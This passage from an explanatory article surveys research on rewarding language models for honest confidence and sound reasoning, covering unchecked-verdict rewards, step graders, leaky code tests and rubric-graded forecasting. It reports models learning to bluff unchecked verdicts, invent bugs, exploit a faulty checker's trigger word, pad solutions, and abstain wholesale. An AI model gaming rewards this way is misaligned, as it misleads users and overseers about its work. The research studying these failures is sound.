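Wu and colleagues tried to train a model without a fact-checker. The model states its confidence in each step of a mathematical solution, and the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. Multiplying these confidences gives an overall confidence for the solution, but this can hide overconfidence in individual steps. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%, which is reasonable for a doubtful solution even though 80% may be far too high for several of the steps. Using the lowest step confidence as the overall confidence instead forces the model to identify its weakest step. With that rule, correct steps had higher confidence than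 incorrect ones 79% of the time, up from 62% before training.

### Paying for a verdict that nobody checks

Some answers are checkable in only one direction. A model that calls a program buggy can prove it with an input that makes the program fail, but no set of tests can prove that a program is correct. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study rewards that pay b points for "correct" without checking, and r points for "buggy" if the failing input works. On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always pays. An honest attempt pays only with probability p, the model's success rate at finding failing inputs. Honesty should therefore survive when

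p × r / b > 1

If attempts succeed 70% of the time and earn 1 point, bluffing wins once the unchecked verdict pays more than 0.7.

They tested the rule with small models on Python programs, logic puzzles, and on school mathematics, where "I don't know" is the verdict that is rewarded without a check. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as honest verdicts in at most 20% of the cases that call for them. Runs with a ratio well below 1 generally collapsed.

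When the ratio is just below 1, the result depends on how fast the model improves. Training makes bluffs more common, but it also raises the success rate of honest attempts, which can lift the ratio above 1 before those attempts die out. On logic puzzles at a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell to between 6% and 48% in four runs, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. In control runs, Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded honest verdicts at random, at the model's original success rate, so improvement brought no extra reward, and every control run below the threshold collapsed.

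Raising the reward for honest verdicts also has a limit. At a ratio of 3, the share of correct programs that two code models recognized as correct fell from 80% to 45% for one and from 74% to 52% for the other. They had learned to report bugs that weren't there. A safer approach is to start with a high reward and lower it once the model's success rate has risen. One logic model trained at a ratio of 0.92 from the start ended between 20% and 47% honest. When it first went through a phase that rewarded only verdicts with valid proof, it ended between 78% and 82% honest.

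The collapsed models still contained information that no longer appeared in their outputs. The researchers fitted a simple classifier to one model's internal activity before training, and the same classifier could still separate the two kinds of logic puzzle in all ten collapsed versions after training.

In the mathematics runs, the model was right about 70% of the time when it answered. By the paper's formula, the ratios of 0.94 and 0.78 correspond to penalties of about 3 and 9 points per wrong answer, or confidence thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9. The model kept answering in the one run with the lower penalty, but by the end of both runs with the higher penalty it answered at most 3% of the problems. Abstaining on the hard problems would have been correct, but school problems vary in difficulty, so the model must also have given up on many that it could solve reliably. A penalty that is right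 for a well-calibrated model can therefore lead a poorly calibrated one to abstain on nearly everything.

### How often one leading model guessed

The independent firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it doesn't answer correctly. The website Live in the Future reported that the share was almost nine in ten for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, even though the model had set the test's accuracy record at 57%.

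This figure could result from training rewards, the model's instructions, or a developer's decision about how cautious its product should be, and it doesn't show which. The rate also doesn't show how many errors a model makes overall, because a model that knows more has fewer questions left to guess on. A low rate isn't necessarily good either, since a model that declined every question would score 0%.

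### Questions without an answer key

Every reward in this section depends on judging whether an answer, or a claim within it, is right. Tan and colleagues assume that each question has a well-defined set of correct answers, and they leave partial credit to future work. Forecasts can be judged this way once the outcome is known, which is why Brier rewards work for them. School mathematics, trivia and code with good tests can also be judged this way.

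Rewards that score confidence against a correct answer mostly don't work for advice. If an importer asks whether to change customs brokers, no answer key lists the right choice, and the importer will never find out how the same shipments would have gone with the other broker. A fact-checker could verify the claims in the advice, such as each broker's fees and licence, but not how the model weighed them. An essay or a plan for a difficult conversation may not have a single correct version.

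For such questions, a developer can ask people for the verdict or use a reward model trained on their choices, as PPO-M and PPO-C do. The formula may still reward honest confidence in that verdict. But the model being trained would then learn to predict whether a rater will approve of an answer, and a confident tone can also influence that approval.

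## Right answers from bad reasoning, and grading each step

An answer key shows whether a solution's final answer is right, but not whether the reasoning supports it. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) gives examples from training runs. In one, the model is asked how many more hours Jo will need to finish a 210-page book if she is on page 90 now and was on page 60 an hour ago. The model calculated that 120 pages remained. It then calculated that Jo had read 60 − 90 = −30 pages in the past hour, dropped the minus sign, and gave the correct answer of 4 hours. When a question has a fixed answer, a lucky answer is one that is correct by chance despite faulty reasoning.

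### What a lucky guess earns

Suppose a model answers a four-option question 200 times. In half the attempts it reasons soundly and gets the right answer 90% of the time, missing the rest through slips such as marking the wrong letter. In the other half it guesses and is right 25% of the time. An outcome reward gives 1 point to each of the 90 correct reasoned answers and 25 correct guesses, so guesses make up 22% of the rewarded answers.

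GRPO gives all 115 of these answers the same advantage, +0.86, so training makes each of them more likely. But the 75 wrong guesses get −1.16 each, so the average advantage is −0.66 for guessing and +0.66 for sound reasoning. The outcome reward is the same for a lucky guess as for a correct derivation, but over many attempts it still favours derivation.

### Labelling and scoring steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained one in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They showed annotators a school maths problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and the annotators marked the first step with a major mistake. The steps before it count as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. The reward model is a language model that learns to predict "correct" or "incorrect" after each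 step, and its probability for "correct" is the step's score.

To compare whole solutions, a developer has to combine their step scores. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, multiply them to estimate the probability that every step is right. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes an argument that adding up the scores during training encourages models to game the reward, and a proposal to use the lowest score instead. Three invented solutions show how these methods differ.

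| Solution | Sum | Product | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps, each scored 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.73 | 0.9 |
| Ten steps, each scored 0.9 | 9.0 | 0.35 | 0.9 |
| Six steps, five scored 0.9 and one scored 0.1 | 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.1 |

Adding the step scores ranks the six-step solution, which has a bad step, above the three-step one, and a model can get a higher score by padding its solutions. Multiplying the scores penalizes both the bad step and length, while taking the lowest score penalizes only the bad step.

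### The first comparisons

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. Each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked one. For each model, annotators then checked the reasoning in 200 solutions with correct final answers.

| Training | Method of picking a solution | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
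|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for right answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating written solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating written solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Rewarding right answers gave nearly the same final accuracy as imitating full solutions, but more of the right answers came from faulty reasoning. One problem asks how many masks a man uses every two days if he changes his mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model reached the right answer, 12, after writing that "there are 2 days in a day". The best system added reinforcement learning against a reward model, and 3.4% of its right answers had faulty reasoning, compared with 14.0% in the best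 earlier work.

The reward model trained only on final answers did almost as well as the one trained on steps. Its step scores agreed with the human step labels more often (85%) than with the final-answer labels it had learned from (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a bad step was easier for it than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, because bad steps in other fields are less likely to spoil the result.

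The reasoning figures are also noisy because annotators often disagreed. The 12.4% in the table would be 2.1% if both annotators had to find a mistake and 22.8% if only one had to.

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used the harder problems of the MATH dataset and collected 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. They had a model write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, then used a reward model to pick one solution per problem. The reward model trained on step labels picked a correct answer for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for one trained on final answers and 69.6% for a majority vote.

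The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison on a smaller scale with identical ones, and the model trained on step labels again did better. These experiments tested only how well a grader picks from finished solutions. Training a model to write solutions that satisfy the grader would be a harder test, because the model can learn the grader's weaknesses.

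### Replacing the human labellers

Later researchers looked for cheaper ways to label steps. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes a method in which a model finishes a partial solution several times. If any attempt reaches the right answer, the steps so far count as correct. To find the first error faster, the method tests the halfway point, then the middle of whichever half contains the error, and so on. With eight attempts per test, a 16-step solution needs about 32 attempts instead of 128.

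This method still depends on the outcome, because it labels a step by whether the model can go on to reach the right answer. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) points out that a wrong step can pass if the model later corrects it, and a correct step can fail if the model can't finish the problem. The method also takes a lot of computation, with almost a million step labels requiring about 23,040 hours on A100 graphics processors.

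*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared reward models trained on labels from humans, a model judge, and sampled continuations. The models trained on human labels were the best at finding errors, despite having the smallest training set, and those trained on continuation labels were the worst. When the models had to pick the best of eight solutions, those trained on continuation labels did best and those trained on human labels did worst. That test counts only final answers, which is what continuation labels predict, so a developer who relied on it would choose the model that was worst at finding bad reasoning.

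Newer graders often write out their reasons before judging a step. *ScalePRM* (2025) trained such a grader without an answer key, then used it to train a model that averaged 41.1% on three mathematics tests. A model trained on an answer key averaged 38%, and one trained with a grader that judged steps without writing reasons averaged 34%. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses step labels from the proof checker Lean to train a grader that reads ordinary language.

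According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), DeepSeek's developers trained R1 without a step grader, rewarding it for correct answers and proper formatting. They thought that checkable answers gave enough guidance and that a step grader would create new ways to cheat.

### Whether outcome rewards teach sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that rewarding right answers is often enough. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning ends in a right answer, β the same chance for unsound reasoning, and p the share of attempts that are sound. In large groups, GRPO's average advantages are

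sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

unsound reasoning: −p(α − β)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as α is greater than β, training makes sound reasoning more common. In the four-option example, α is 0.9, β is 0.25 and p is 0.5, which gives the +0.66 and −0.66 above.

The assumption can fail even when nobody reasons badly on purpose. Suppose the importer only wants a yes or no, and every shipment has a 70% chance of clearing. Careful reasoning about the papers and the port leads to "yes" and is right 70% of the time, but so is always writing "yes" without reasoning. α therefore equals β, and the reward doesn't favour careful reasoning.

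Training can also reinforce a bad method while the assumption holds, because β is an average over all unsound attempts. Suppose 50% of attempts are sound and right 90% of the time, 40% are blind guesses that are right 25% of the time, and 10% use a shortcut, such as picking the longest option, that is right 80% of the time. The average reward is 0.63, so training reinforces the shortcut along with the sound reasoning. Training starts to discourage the shortcut only when guesses are rare enough that the average exceeds 0.8. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training can reinforce incorrect reasoning when a model's biases happen to produce right answers.

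Wen and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after training on answers. Earlier researchers had found that untrained models solve as many problems as trained ones if given enough attempts at each, but Wen and colleagues suspected that many of those successes were luck. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. When they counted a correct answer only if an 8-billion-parameter model also judged the reasoning sound, the trained model clearly outperformed the untrained one on two recent AIME exams at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The benefit of training was less clear on two easier test sets, and a set with many physics problems showed no benefit.

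However, training didn't remove the bad reasoning. In their own training run, the model learned to answer most of the easier questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of its solutions still contained flaws. Once the model always gets a question right, rewarding right answers can't improve its reasoning on that question any further.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured two other properties. Causal importance is how much the answer depends on the written reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after each token (a word or part of a word), made the model answer at once, and compared its probability for its final answer with the probability after the full reasoning:

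causal importance = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

Here p_k is the probability after k tokens, p_T is the probability after all of them, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal. A score near zero means that the model's answer was fixed before it wrote any reasoning. Sufficiency is how often another model, GPT-4o-mini, gives the same answer from the reasoning alone as from the reasoning and the question together, after the experimenters remove the stated answer.

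Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle with a reward for right answers. The causal importance of the model's reasoning fell on 19 of them, and its sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures improved reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where both ended up low, a model trained to answer without any reasoning did about 5 points better than one trained to reason. On the other tasks, the model trained to reason did 18 points better.

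These results are compatible with those of Wen and colleagues, because a sound argument that the model wrote after settling on an answer would pass their test but score zero for causal importance. The tasks also differ. Flawed reasoning rarely solves a hard competition problem, so β is low and training strongly favours sound reasoning. A small model can learn to solve some matrix puzzles without using its written steps, and when it does, the quality of those steps has little effect on the reward.

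Yu and colleagues also found two ways to raise these scores. On eight tasks with scores near zero, they first trained the model to imitate 64 explanations by a stronger model. After the usual training on answers, causal importance reached about 0.4 and sufficiency about 0.65. Without the explanations, causal importance was 0.05 and sufficiency was less than 0.1. Adding either measure to the reward also raised both, without lowering accuracy.

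### Wrong programs that pass their tests

Programs are usually graded by running tests, and a wrong program that passes them all is a false positive. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured how these false positives affect training, with the main analyses preregistered. Zhang trained two sets of copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 tasks, rewarding one set using the original tests, about three per task, and the other using about a hundred extra tests per task.

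Of the programs that earned a reward from the original tests, 8.82% failed the extra ones. Zhang audited all 2,821 of these and found that 1,342, or 47.6%, were truly wrong. The others mostly failed because of faults in the extra tests, such as invalid inputs. About 4% of the rewarded programs were therefore wrong.

The model didn't appear to learn to seek out these errors. Their share did not grow beyond its level in the first steps of training, even in a run twice as long. On the task that produced the most of them, all 55 wrong programs differed from one another, and untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. On new tasks, the copies trained with the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower than the others, and the margin of error ruled out a gap of more than 0.75 points.

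Two other small models gave similar results. The audit and the analysis of learning were exploratory, and the results could differ with larger models or much longer training.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the kind of error a checker makes matters more than how often it makes errors. In one of those studies, a faulty checker gave credit to answers that contained the trigger "python". The model learned to exploit this, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. Zhang's wrong programs had no such shared feature for the model to learn.

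### The costs of grading steps

Human labels for individual reasoning steps are expensive and often wrong. Uesato and colleagues discarded about 20% of theirs, mostly because annotators disagreed too often. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in Lightman and colleagues' dataset are incorrect.

Knowing the final answer may also affect how graders judge the steps. Someone who sees the correct "4 hours" may excuse Jo's −30 pages as a notation slip. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) tells a model judge to decide whether a step is correct "even if" the later steps reach the right answer, but the judge still reads those steps. A similar instruction didn't remove the bias in Baron and Hershey's subjects, though recent model judges caught most of the obvious nonsense in Lukassen and colleagues' test.

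Hiding the later steps from the grader would prevent this, but knowing the solution helps a grader catch mistakes. *ContextRL* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge a full worked solution instead of only the final answer, so that the judge can reject right answers with poor reasoning. As a compromise, graders could see a worked solution, but only the steps of the response up to the one they are judging.

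A model trained on step scores can also learn to write steps that score well without being sound. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) found that 43% of the reward one model gained in such training disappeared when the researchers rephrased its solutions without changing the mathematics. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a small model rewarded only for its steps often wrote long solutions that contradicted themselves, although each step looked plausible.

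Most of this work concerns mathematics, where a step is usually right or wrong. *PRO-Step* (2026) extends step grading to questions that require looking things up, and its grader checks both the logic of each step and whether the retrieved text supports it. For the customs forecast, a grader could likewise confirm that the papers are in order and that the port has a backlog. But there is no reference solution for how much the backlog should lower the chance of clearing by Friday.

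## Rubrics that grade a forecast without knowing the result

A rubric is a list of criteria with points for each, like a teacher's marking scheme. It can partly stand in for the missing reference solution. On Monday, a judge who doesn't know the right probability can still check whether a customs forecast names its sources and considers a delay. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how to train a model on such grades. Each prompt has its own criteria, and the reward is a weighted average of the scores:

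reward = (w₁c₁ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + … + w_k)

Here c₁ to c_k are the scores on k criteria, and w₁ to w_k are their weights. A right-or-wrong reward is the special case where the only criterion is whether the answer matches the key.

Rubrics can also supplement an answer key. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, describes a study that used right-or-wrong rewards for closed problems and rubric rewards for open questions. Using both worked better than using either alone.

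### Fifteen criteria for a forecast

In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) used a rubric to train DeepForecaster, a 35-billion-parameter model that searches the web before it forecasts. They wanted to avoid rewards based on resolved events, which depend on luck and take months to arrive.

DeepForecaster does its research in segments. After each line of inquiry, it updates a notebook with its current probabilities, the reasons for them, the evidence so far and the remaining questions. The software then deletes the raw search results, and the model continues from the original question and the notebook.

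Another model, GLM-5.2, grades each segment. It gives 0, 1 or 2 points on each of 15 criteria, three for each of five dimensions. A dimension's score is its points divided by six, and U is the average of the five scores. The reward is

r = U if the segment has no fatal error, and r = −1 if it has one

Fatal errors include fabricated facts, a notebook that distorts the evidence, a switch to a different event or date, and invalid probabilities.

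The judge grades each forecast without knowing the result, and is instructed not to guess it or make its own forecast. All the questions used for rubric training resolved after that training ended, so the answers could not have leaked to the judge or the model.

Suppose the model researches the shipment on Monday. It reports complete papers, a two-day backlog announced in a port notice that day, and extra inspections mentioned on a trade blog. It adds that 80% of similar shipments cleared within the week last year, but puts the chance for this one at 70% because of the backlog. A judge might grade this forecast as follows.

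| Dimension | What earns points | Customs forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Looking for facts that could change the forecast, covering the main unknowns, stopping when results repeat | 5 of 6: didn't look up how often customs inspects such cargo |
| Evidence | Naming reliable sources, checking that they are current and relevant, treating rumours with caution | 4 of 6: repeated the blog's claim without checking it |
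| Inference | Separating facts from assumptions, considering the main alternative, explaining how the evidence leads to the outcome | 5 of 6: didn't explain how a two-day backlog could delay clearance past Friday |
| Probability | Favouring the outcome that the evidence favours, starting from a base rate or market price and leaving room for doubt, making changes in proportion to new evidence | 5 of 6: gave no reason for lowering the chance by ten points and not five or twenty |
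| History | Keeping the notebook accurate, preserving conflicting evidence, passing on what the next segment needs | Not graded, because there is no notebook yet |

When a segment has no notebook, Chai and colleagues average the other four dimensions, which here gives 19/24, or 0.79. The forecast earns that score whether or not the shipment clears. If the model had invented the port notice, it would get −1.

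The rubric constrains the probability much less than it constrains the argument. A forecast of 95% from the same evidence would lose at most three more points, all for probability, and still score at least 0.67. A forecast of 60% might score the same as one of 70%, since the evidence could justify either. Over many resolved shipments, a Brier score would show which figure was right, but this judge can only check whether the model gave a defensible reason for its figure.

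### Results on two small tests

Chai and colleagues first trained the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on sample research runs, chosen regardless of whether their forecasts had come true. They then trained it with rubric rewards on 680 questions, using either PPO or GRPO. For comparison, they applied the rubric to the original model without the notebook, with one reward for the whole search.

They tested the models on ForecastBench, a public set of questions about markets and statistical series, and on Polymarket questions that resolved within days. The Polymarket Brier scores below for the two models trained without a notebook are calculated from the published gap between each model's score and the market's.

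| Training | Brier score, ForecastBench (229 questions) | Brier score, Polymarket (126 questions) | Right outcome, Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, no notebook | 0.198 | 0.221 | 88 of 126 |
| Rubric with PPO, no notebook | 0.197 | 0.238 | 82 of 126 |
| Rubric with GRPO, no notebook | 0.179 | 0.162 | 93 of 126 |
| Sample runs, notebook | 0.192 | 0.162 | 98 of 126 |
| Sample runs, then rubric with PPO, notebook | 0.151 | 0.147 | 97 of 126 |
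| Sample runs, then rubric with GRPO, notebook | 0.176 | 0.160 | 97 of 126 |

The best result was on ForecastBench, where the score fell from 0.192 to 0.151 after rubric training with PPO. Without the notebook, PPO barely changed that score and made the model worse than the untrained one on the Polymarket questions. The segmented procedure may have helped by giving the model feedback on each stage of its research, but the notebook models had also learned from sample runs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the segments. On a third test, FutureX, rubric training with PPO did not improve on training with the sample runs alone.

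Both test sets are small. If two models' Brier scores on a single question typically differ by 0.2, the standard error of the average difference is about 0.013 on 229 questions and 0.018 on 126. The ForecastBench gain would then be about three standard errors, but the Polymarket gain of 0.015 would be less than one. Outcomes of questions about the same week's weather or share prices also tend to be correlated, which makes the true uncertainty larger.

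The PPO model was right on all 26 Polymarket questions where it gave one outcome more than a 90% chance. That is a good sign for calibration, though a model with 90% accuracy on such forecasts would still get all 26 right about 6% of the time.

Chai and colleagues report no comparison with a model trained on outcomes. Their results therefore suggest that a rubric can improve forecasts, but not that it works better than the Brier rewards that Turtel and colleagues used.

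Some of the improvement could also come from copying prediction markets. The rubric lets a forecast start from a market price, and the models could look prices up. One question asked whether a character in a television episode would say "Leprechaun". The GRPO model began at 4%, then read that a central character was half-leprechaun and found a high price for "yes" on Polymarket. It used both in its forecast and ended at 95%. The word was spoken. Market prices had a Brier score of 0.134 on the Polymarket questions, better than any of the models, so following them more often would raise both accuracy and rubric scores. This is a sensible way to forecast, but it doesn't help with questions that have no market.

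### Errors that leave accuracy unchanged

Chai and colleagues examined 150 research runs by leading models on 30 Polymarket questions, checking by hand for errors such as overstated evidence and unsupported changes in probability. Runs with errors predicted the right outcome about as often as runs without them. The researchers conclude that outcomes make poor rewards because they can't reveal faulty reasoning, so a grader has to look at the reasoning.

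But the same result raises doubts about the rubric. If removing an error doesn't make forecasts more accurate, rewarding its removal may only make them look more careful. Honest sources help the importer check a forecast, but the importer mainly needs the probability to be right.

The errors may still do harm that this comparison can't detect. With only thirty questions, luck could have a large effect on the results. The comparison also counted only whether the forecast favoured the right outcome, so 60% and 95% counted the same when the event happened. Detecting an unsupported jump from 60% to 95% would require a measure such as the Brier score and many questions.

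Chai and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for grading segments. They prove that rubric rewards can give the same average training signal as the final score, with less noise. The proof requires an ideal rubric, whose score for each segment is

expected final score after the segment − expected final score before it

Suppose the model starts at 80%, reads the port notice and moves to 70%, which is the true chance. Its expected Brier score improves from 0.22 to 0.21, so the ideal rubric would give that segment 0.01. A segment that adds a well-sourced but irrelevant fact would get zero. The proof doesn't show that the 15 criteria come close to this ideal.

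Their records of how forecasts changed during research give mixed evidence. On ForecastBench, the PPO model's Brier score improved from 0.200 at its first notebook entry to 0.160 at its last. Over the same span, the GRPO model's average confidence rose from 69.8% to 74.9%, but its Brier score worsened from 0.176 to 0.183.

### Whether good explanations come with accurate forecasts

Forecasting tournaments provide a much larger test of process grades, because people submit written reasons with their probabilities and the events later resolve. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied a tournament on world politics that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. In its last season, forecasters who had already made forecasts on the same questions rated the usefulness of other people's explanations from 1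 to 5, using a checklist of good forecasting habits. The raters didn't see the writer's probability, and the questions were still open.

Karvetski and colleagues compared 58,104 of these ratings, covering 5,190 explanations, with the accuracy of the forecasts. They measured accuracy by how much a forecast's Brier score beat that of the median recent forecast on the same question. They also had GPT-4o score each explanation from 0 to 2 on 60 reasoning markers, such as using base rates or relying on gut feeling. A statistical model combined the marker scores into one grade, with weights fitted to results from earlier seasons.

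| Data and grade | Correlation with accuracy, single forecasts | Correlation with accuracy, averages for each forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament, human ratings | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Tournament, 60 markers | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Later study, human ratings | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Later study, 60 markers | 0.16 | 0.46 |

In the tournament, human ratings were almost unrelated to the accuracy of single forecasts but had a correlation of 0.62 with length, measured as the square root of the word count. Length was itself almost unrelated to accuracy. Disagreement among raters doesn't explain the weak relation between ratings and accuracy. Pairs of raters had an average correlation of only 0.33, but each explanation had about 11 ratings, and by the standard formula the average of 11 such ratings has a reliability of about 0.84, where 1 means no noise. The average ratings therefore mostly measured something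 other than accuracy.

The comparison favours the markers in three ways. GPT-4o had the forecaster's probability, which the human raters did not see. The markers' weights came from past results, and GPT-4o's training data may have covered these events. The difference between the forecaster-level correlations, 0.40 and 0.50, was not statistically significant, since only 141 forecasters had enough rated explanations.

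Grades from even a perfect grader would correlate only weakly with the accuracy of single forecasts. Suppose shipments have a 70% chance of clearing, half the forecasts say 70% and half say 95%, and a grader always rates the 70% forecasts higher. The correlation between the grades and the Brier scores of single forecasts is only about 0.10, because whether the shipment clears affects the score far more than the quality of the forecast does. If each forecaster makes 100 forecasts, always saying 70% or always saying 95%, the correlation between average grades and average Brier scores rises to 0.70.

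Karvetski and colleagues remove only some of this luck by comparing each forecast with the crowd. In a separate analysis across seasons, a forecaster's past accuracy correlated at only 0.13 with the accuracy of single forecasts, slightly below the markers' 0.16. For a forecaster's average accuracy over a season, past accuracy did best, at 0.70, against 0.55 for the markers. The raters' 0.07 therefore doesn't prove that their grades are useless, but they did miss useful information, since the markers reached 0.23 on the same explanations.

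The same arithmetic applies to Chai and colleagues' comparison of runs with and without errors. Even if all 150 runs were independent, a correlation below about 0.16 would be within two standard errors of zero. The runs covered only 30 questions, so a correlation as strong as the markers' 0.23 could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Better at finding weak reasoning

The markers were much better at identifying poor forecasts than excellent ones. Karvetski and colleagues sorted all 55,463 forecasts in their main sample into nine equal groups by the grades the markers gave them. In the lowest group, the average Brier score was 0.13 worse than the crowd's. By the third group, the gap had narrowed to 0.04. The average score then improved by only 0.01 within the middle three groups and 0.02 within the top three.

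A likely reason is that a visible fault is a better clue to a forecast's quality than the absence of faults. If an explanation leaves out a known backlog at the port, the forecast probably doesn't account for it either. But two careful explanations can differ in ways the text doesn't show, such as whether "similar shipments" was the right comparison. A reward based on these markers could therefore teach a model to avoid bad habits but would give it little guidance once those habits were gone.

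In the later study, Karvetski and colleagues applied the markers, with their tournament weights, to 42,809 explanations from different forecasters doing a different task. The questions resolved in summer 2025, after GPT-4o's training data ended. This time human ratings of an explanation's helpfulness did slightly better than the markers on single forecasts. The markers did better on forecasters' averages and were again most informative at the low end. Length was still the strongest single predictor of human ratings, with a correlation of 0.53. Human process grades can therefore be stronger than they were in the tournament, and a rubric that works in one setting needs testing in another.

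### Which expressions of confidence predict accuracy

Several markers measure how an explanation expresses confidence or doubt. The table gives each marker's coefficient in the tournament data, which is the change in accuracy associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in that marker, holding the other markers and word count constant. The two columns use different accuracy scales, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

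| Marker | Single forecasts | Averages for each forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| The doubt in the text matches the probability | +0.025 | +0.054 |
| The text calls an outcome inevitable or impossible | +0.017 | +0.046 |
| The forecaster says the question is too complex to forecast | 0.000 | +0.019 |
| The forecaster admits to guessing | +0.003 | +0.007 |
| The text speculates with words such as "could" and "might" | −0.009 | −0.033 |
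| The text says that the event will or won't happen, or is nearly certain | −0.024 | −0.019 |

Extreme confidence had the largest negative coefficient for single forecasts. But words such as "could" and "might" were also associated with worse forecasts, and calling something inevitable or impossible was associated with better ones. The markers for extreme confidence and impossibility overlap, so each coefficient measures a marker's association with forecast quality only when the other marker is held constant. Karvetski and colleagues made no prediction about claims of impossibility because these can be justified, for example when a treaty needs ten signatures by tomorrow and has none.

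The best sign was agreement between the explanation and the probability. For example, an explanation that stresses the port's backlog fits a 70% forecast but not a 99% one. A grader has to see the probability to check this, and the human raters couldn't see it.

The raters could see the extreme wording, however, and it barely affected their ratings after controlling for the other markers and length, even though it was the kind of language that most strongly predicted a bad forecast. Another marker, stating separate levels of confidence in different parts of an argument, was especially relevant to honest hedging but appeared in fewer than 1% of explanations, too few to analyse.

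### Reference answers written with hindsight

A grader can compare a forecast with a reference account of what mattered instead of relying on general criteria. *WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) tests a model on 345 resolved questions and scores the result, the evidence and the reasoning separately. The model receives a simulated date and can search only articles from before it. The result score measures whether the forecast was right. The evidence score is the share of the articles the model used that belong to a reference collection. The model also draws a graph of events and their causes, and the reasoning score is the share of five key events from a reference graph that the model's graph includes.

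They tested six models on up to 120 of the questions, leaving out those that a model might have known about from its training.

| Setting | Articles in the reference collection: right forecasts, wrong forecasts | Key events included: right forecasts, wrong forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Graph without search | Not applicable | 5.1%, 4.7% |
| Search without a graph | 63.7%, 61.5% | Not applicable |
| Search and graph | 62.6%, 48.0% | 10.8%, 8.0% |

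High scores for evidence and reasoning were associated with correct forecasts mainly when models both searched and drew a graph. But asking for the graph lowered average accuracy from 68.8% to 64.4%. Chi and colleagues suggest that the models found relevant events but had trouble turning them into a probability, a step that Chai and colleagues' rubric can barely check.

These scores depend on the outcome, because a language model wrote each reference graph after the question had resolved. It chose the key events by how strongly they seemed to have influenced the result. Suppose customs pulls the container for inspection on Wednesday and holds it past Friday. The inspection becomes a key event, and a forecast that warned of one earns credit. If the shipment clears, the same warning may earn nothing, although it was just as reasonable on Monday.

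Hindsight may also explain some of the gap between right and wrong forecasts. A model that leans towards the actual result will tend to cite articles that support it, and the reference collection probably contains more of those. Human reviewers who checked 492 reference events rejected 23% for factual errors, such as a wrong date or a source that didn't support the claim. They accepted 68.3% and left the rest unresolved. Chi and colleagues caution that the graphs are only an approximate guide to what caused each result.

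### How a rubric can reward length and ritual hedging

A rubric's wording can bring back the bias towards length found in human ratings. Criteria that give points for mentioning sources, alternatives and doubts favour longer answers, because each added sentence can earn another point. Chai and colleagues told their judge not to reward length, the number of searches or the use of the rubric's own terms. Responses still grew by 14% during rubric training with PPO and by 24% with GRPO. Most of the added text was reasoning, which may have been useful, but a Brier score can't measure how much of it was padding.

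Hedging can become a ritual in the same way. If the customs model ends every forecast with "unexpected delays remain possible", a lenient judge might award a point for leaving room for doubt. That would raise the overconfident 95% forecast's score from 0.67 to 0.71 without changing the probability, and the importer would learn nothing from a hedge attached to every answer. A stricter criterion would give credit for a doubt only if it is specific to the shipment and changes the probability, as when a two-day backlog lowers the chance from 80% to 70%.

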